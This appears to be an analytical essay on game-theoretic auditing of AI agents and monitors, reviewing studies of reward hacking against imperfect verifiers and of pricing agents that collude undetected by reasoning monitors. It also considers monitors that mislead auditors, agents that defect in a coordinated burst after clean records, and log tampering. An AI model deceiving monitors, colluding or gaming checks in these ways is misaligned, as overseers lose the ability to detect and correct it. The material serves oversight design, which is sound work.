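In their own game, gradual adjustment can produce swings that never die out. In the earlier example, the agent misbehaves 1% of the time in equilibrium and the monitor checks 10% of answers. If *m* is the rate of misbehaviour and *p* the rate of checking, the agent gains 1 − 10*p* from misbehaving and the monitor gains 200*m* − 2 from a check. Suppose each side changes its rate in proportion to its gain, at the same speed, and that checking starts at 14% instead of 10%. Misbehaviour then falls, so checks become less worthwhile and the monitor cuts back, and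 misbehaving becomes worthwhile again. Checking keeps swinging between 6% and 14%, and misbehaviour between 0.1% and 1.9%.

The averages over a full cycle are still 10% and 1%, so the equilibrium is a fair guide to the long run here, though a poor one for any particular week. If both sides update at once in larger steps, the swings also grow, and the averages may drift once one of the rates reaches zero.

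After deployment, an agent with fixed weights may not respond to the audit rate. Raising the rate then catches more violations but deters none, unless the agent can learn the new rate from its instructions or from what it observes. In the Leipzig experiment on theft and inspection, people didn't play the equilibrium exactly either, but they did react to a larger fine.

### Keeping a promise to audit

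An announced audit rate works only if the auditor keeps to it. One way to compare such promises is by how much the auditor would save by breaking them. An auditor who promises 101 audits a day, at a cost of 1 each, could save 101 a day by skipping them once the agent complies. If the agent's loss from being caught rises from 9 to 99, 11 audits a day are enough, and the auditor could save only 11. But a loss that large may require the developer to withdraw a profitable product, and the agent may have good reason to doubt that the developer would do so.

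The developer also has to act on what audits find. Suppose the agent expects the developer to impose the loss of 9 only half of the time, and to let it keep its gain of 1 otherwise. The agent then expects to lose 4 on average when caught, and the necessary audit rate doubles from 10% to 20%. If the loss is 99 but the agent expects the developer to impose it only 5% of the time, the average loss is also 4, so the necessary audit rate is still 20%.

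### Audits that a monitor can mislead

Human auditors who check an accusation will often start from the monitor's explanation of what is wrong. A monitor that writes persuasively could therefore influence both the decision to audit and the audit itself.

Let *e* be the share of audited false accusations that the auditor wrongly upholds. Take the earlier monitor that gains 1 whenever the auditor stops an action and loses 9 when an audit exposes a false accusation. If the auditor checks a share *p* of accusations and acts on the rest, a false accusation now earns 1 − 10*p*(1 − *e*) on average. Deterring it requires

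*p* = 1 / [10(1 − *e*)]

To deter the monitor, an auditor who is never fooled must check 10% of accusations, one who is fooled half of the time must check 20%, and one who is fooled 80% of the time must check 50%. An auditor who is fooled 90% of the time must check every accusation, and if the auditor is fooled more often than that, no amount of auditing deters the monitor.

A developer could estimate *e* by testing auditors on accusations it knows are false. These should be as persuasive as the monitor can make them, since clumsy ones would make the auditors look more reliable than they are. An average could also overstate their reliability, because auditors who are fooled 20% of the time overall might be fooled every time by one kind of argument, and a monitor that discovered this would use only that kind.

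Training against an imperfect check can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the automatic check covered only the last two digits. At the start, the training examples were 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that would pass the check, and 40% answers that would fail it. Over 20 rounds of training, the model's reward rose while its share of correct answers fell.

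Adding random audits of accepted answers to the training reversed this. Correct answers became more common and fewer wrong answers passed, even when the audits covered only a quarter of accepted answers. That is encouraging for an auditor who can do few audits, but unlike many accusations, digit puzzles and the coding problems in the solver-auditor experiment have definite right answers.

Reading an AI system's written reasoning may be a particularly unreliable way to audit it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which copies of a small reasoning model set prices for competing firms. Each unit cost $1 to produce, the competitive price was about $1.47, and two firms acting as a monopoly would have charged about $1.93. The researchers measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly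 profit.

Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations moved its pricing from almost perfectly competitive (0.01) to strongly collusive (0.78). Another language model read the reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion at between 32% and 34% throughout. A panel of seven judge models found no significant relation either.

The researchers left most of the reading to models because the reasoning averaged thousands of tokens, and they doubted that people would judge it well without much effort. The models' judgements seemed sensible when people spot-checked them, but the researchers did not measure human accuracy. Altering activations is also an unusual intervention. When the researchers instead instructed the agents to collude, a judge model's average score for the reasoning rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10, so the judges could recognise some collusion. But an auditor who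 looked at the prices and profits would not have needed the reasoning. Where such records exist, audits based on them come closer to what the theory assumes.

### Penalties that may not matter

The same theory assumes that the monitor has something to lose. A developer can reduce a monitor's reward, retrain it or replace it, but whether the monitor loses anything as a result depends on its aims. In the inspection game, the audit rate needed to deter violations is *g*/(*g* + *L*), where *g* is the monitor's gain from an undetected violation and *L* is its loss if caught. If being caught only cancels the gain, *L* is zero and the rate is 100%, so the auditor would have to catch every violation. A monitor that cares only about getting one dangerous action past the auditor might be in this position, because it loses nothing if it is retired afterwards.

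*TRUST* (2025) proposes a decentralised network of auditors to check the reasoning of language models. Its central theorem is that honest auditing makes a profit and malicious auditing a loss, under statistical and economic conditions that the designer can adjust. Profit and loss matter to a person or company that runs an auditor for money, but they affect the AI system only indirectly, for instance if its operator retrains or replaces it after losing money. An operator will do that only for lies that are discovered, so the systems that survive may be those whose lies are hardest to detect.

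### Clean records and rare disasters

Many of the calculations treat an agent's actions as separate cases. But an AI system's actions can all have a common cause, such as the same weights responding to the same date or instruction.

Suppose an agent behaves safely for 99 days, and on day 100 all of its 1,000 actions are dangerous. An auditor who checks 50 random actions a day will have checked 4,950 over the first 99 days and found none that were dangerous. If the actions were independent, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.06% are dangerous. On day 100, the auditor finds 50 dangerous actions and misses the other 950.

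Over the 100 days, that is an average of 10 dangerous actions a day, of which the auditor finds 0.5. These averages are the same as in the running example, so the auditor cannot use them to tell the two agents apart. Faster results would help here. If each audit finished before the agent's next action, and the auditor stopped the agent at the first finding, only about 19 dangerous actions would get through instead of 950.

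A common cause behind the monitors' behaviour can also help the auditor. If 1,000 copies of a monitor share the same weights, one proven lie is evidence about all of them, and the developer can withdraw them together. But shared errors make agreement between monitors less informative.

Averages are also misleading when a single violation could be disastrous. In the inspection game without commitment, the agent violates in 5% of actions when an audit costs 1 and catching a violation prevents a harm of 20. If the harm is a million instead, the agent violates in one action in a million, or about once in 1,000 days at 1,000 actions a day. In both cases, the auditor misses 90% of violations, and the average loss from missed violations is 0.9 per action.

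Two audit rules with the same average results should be equally good for an auditor who can absorb any loss, but not for a developer facing harm it could not repair. Comparing the rules by their averages would hide this difference. For actions that could cause such harm, it may make more sense to require a human check every time before the agent proceeds, and to audit the rest at random.

### When the AI and the human share most of their aims

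Some models assume far less conflict. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI agent chooses at each step whether to act on its own or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. The paper mainly addresses failures without hostile intent, such as people relying too much on an agent or being unable to keep up with its decisions.

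The paper's first theorem is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the human does not lose by it, provided two conditions hold. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, meaning that whenever one player alone changes its behaviour, a shared function Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's value. Each player's value is then Φ plus a private term that depends only on what the other player does. Second, the human's private term must not fall when the agent acts instead of asking.

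In the proof, the agent's private term stays the same when it switches from asking to acting, because that term depends only on the human. Its gain must therefore come from a rise in Φ. The human's value changes by the same rise in Φ plus the change in the human's private term. The human's private term does not fall, so the human cannot lose.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. The theorem is then almost obvious, because anything that benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a strict shutdown protocol that satisfies the conditions without identical rewards.

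The guarantee is weaker when the human's and the agent's aims differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and γ is the weight on the next step relative to this one, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by not asking. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 4. In one of the paper's simulations, the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 50 for a safety violation. A difference in aims of 0.125 per step would raise the limit to 50, so the guarantee would no longer rule out a violation. Small differences in aims can therefore weaken the guarantee considerably when the agent works for a long time.

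Their second theorem uses a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions and subtracts a small amount for asking and for overseeing. It assumes that at least one pair of agent and human policies is completely safe. The safe pair with the least oversight is an equilibrium in the limited sense that neither side alone can reduce oversight further while keeping the pair safe. If the penalty for violations is large enough and a further mild condition holds, the same pair is also the best choice when unsafe policies are allowed.

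In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the two players learned to avoid all violations with oversight at about 28% of steps. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. The models learned to ask and to oversee mostly at the risky points. However, a language model played the human, so the experiment can't show how well people would direct their attention.

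Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, keeps the shared reward but gives each side private information. The human knows how much each outcome matters, and the AI knows how good its proposed action is.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast way to take an item from a shelf. The action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and only the robot can tell which. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so her expected value for the action is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would allow it if the robot asked. Asking subtracts 100 from the payoff. The robot expects that asking won't change her decision, so it goes ahead without asking, even when the shelf is damaged.

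The result is better if the robot and the operator both treat a question as a sign of damage, because the operator then stops the action. The robot is only 50% sure that the operator is the type who would want this, but asking about damaged shelves still improves the average result by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Tong proves which joint rule is best for a single round and compares it with the rule of an operator who ignores the meaning of a question. The harm that only the second rule allows is the loss caused by questions that aren't credible. A partial analysis of repeated rounds suggests that the operator can learn to oversee from both outcomes and the robot's earlier questions.

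The questions are credible because the robot has no reason to mislead the operator, and they could remain credible even if the robot made many errors. After a question, the operator should stop the action if the probability of damage is above 430/1,270, or about 34%. The probability stays above that threshold unless the robot also asks about more than 84% of sound shelves. But a robot that gained from accidents would never ask about damaged shelves, and in both models the human can't override an AI that doesn't ask. The results are therefore useful for designing cooperation with a well-meaning monitor, but offer little protection against one with opposed aims.

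### How language models respond to being watched

The pricing experiments also tested whether agents collude less when they know about monitoring. The researchers told some agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both to make sure they were not colluding. The table gives the average collusion score under three kinds of instruction.

| What the agents were told about monitoring | Maximise profit | Hint that cooperation pays | Explicit instruction to collude |
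|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Behaviour monitored | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Thoughts monitored | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Both monitored | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Agents with the ordinary instruction to maximise profit colluded somewhat less when they knew that someone was monitoring their behaviour, but the drop is not large compared with the 95% intervals, which extend 0.10 to 0.23 on either side of each average. Agents given a hint to cooperate colluded much more when told that their thoughts were being monitored, and this difference is large compared with the intervals. But it disappeared when the instructions mentioned monitoring of both thoughts and behaviour, so it is hard to say what caused it.

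These results are weaker evidence against deterrence than they might appear, because the instructions mentioned monitoring but specified neither a penalty nor a probability of detection. Even in theory, an agent that faces no penalty has no reason to change its prices.

Another test did include fines, set by another copy of the model. With two firms, the collusion score fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, and with three firms it rose from 0.15 to 0.31. But the copy setting the fines had instructions to keep them as small as possible, and they came to only about 3% to 5% of profits. Fines that small would probably not have deterred a perfectly rational firm either, since two firms with the ordinary instruction earned about 23% more than the competitive profit when there were no fines.

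A different result is stronger evidence against the assumption of best responses. The researchers gave the model a problem with a single seller, so it had no competitor to consider. It earned about 72% of the highest possible profit when the problem used the usual words for price and profit, but only about 24% when letters such as X and Y replaced those words. The payoffs were the same, so a player that responded only to payoffs would have done equally well both times.

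The main model in these experiments had only 7 billion parameters, and more capable models may behave differently. When the researchers told the small model to avoid collusion, it raised its average price to $1.90 and earned less. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction and priced almost exactly at the competitive level. Adding a warning that penalties could be catastrophic for the business made no difference, since its prices were already competitive. The reported tests of GPT-5.4 included no fines and no stated chance of detection, so they can't show how it would respond to an audit rate.

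The pricing agents were competitors, and neither had the job of reporting on the other. The solver-auditor experiment is closer to the inspection game. Its monitor stopped checking under fixed rewards, but inaccurate tests could explain that just as well as the theory does.

### Preparing for the worst case

Assuming that the monitor plays a best response can also be a precaution. An audit rule that is safe against a monitor that never makes a mistake should also be safe against a weaker one, so the auditor doesn't need to predict how capable the monitor is. This argument is sound for rules that work by catching dangerous actions. For example, random sampling with 50 audits finds an average of 0.5 out of 10 dangerous actions, however capable the monitor is.

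It fails for rules that work by deterrence. Suppose the auditor announces an audit rate of 10.1%, as in the earlier example. An agent that responds perfectly never violates, and the auditor loses about 0.1 per action, the cost of the audits. If a less capable agent doesn't understand the announcement and violates in 5% of actions, the auditor misses about 45 of the 50 violations in 1,000 actions. With a harm of 20 for each missed violation, the loss including audits is about 1 per action, ten times the loss with the perfect opponent.

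The guarantee from random sampling also covers only the moves in the model, which assumes that the auditor draws from a complete list of actions. If the monitor could delete ten entries from the log, the guarantee would fall to zero. Dresher warned about this kind of tampering. Before relying on the calculation, a developer would need to ensure that the monitor can't alter the log.

Worst-case rules can waste information too, since random sampling makes no use of an honest monitor's accusations. An auditor who uses accusations and deterrence should therefore also calculate how much harm an agent could do if it ignored the incentives, and restrict its permissions if that harm would be unacceptable.
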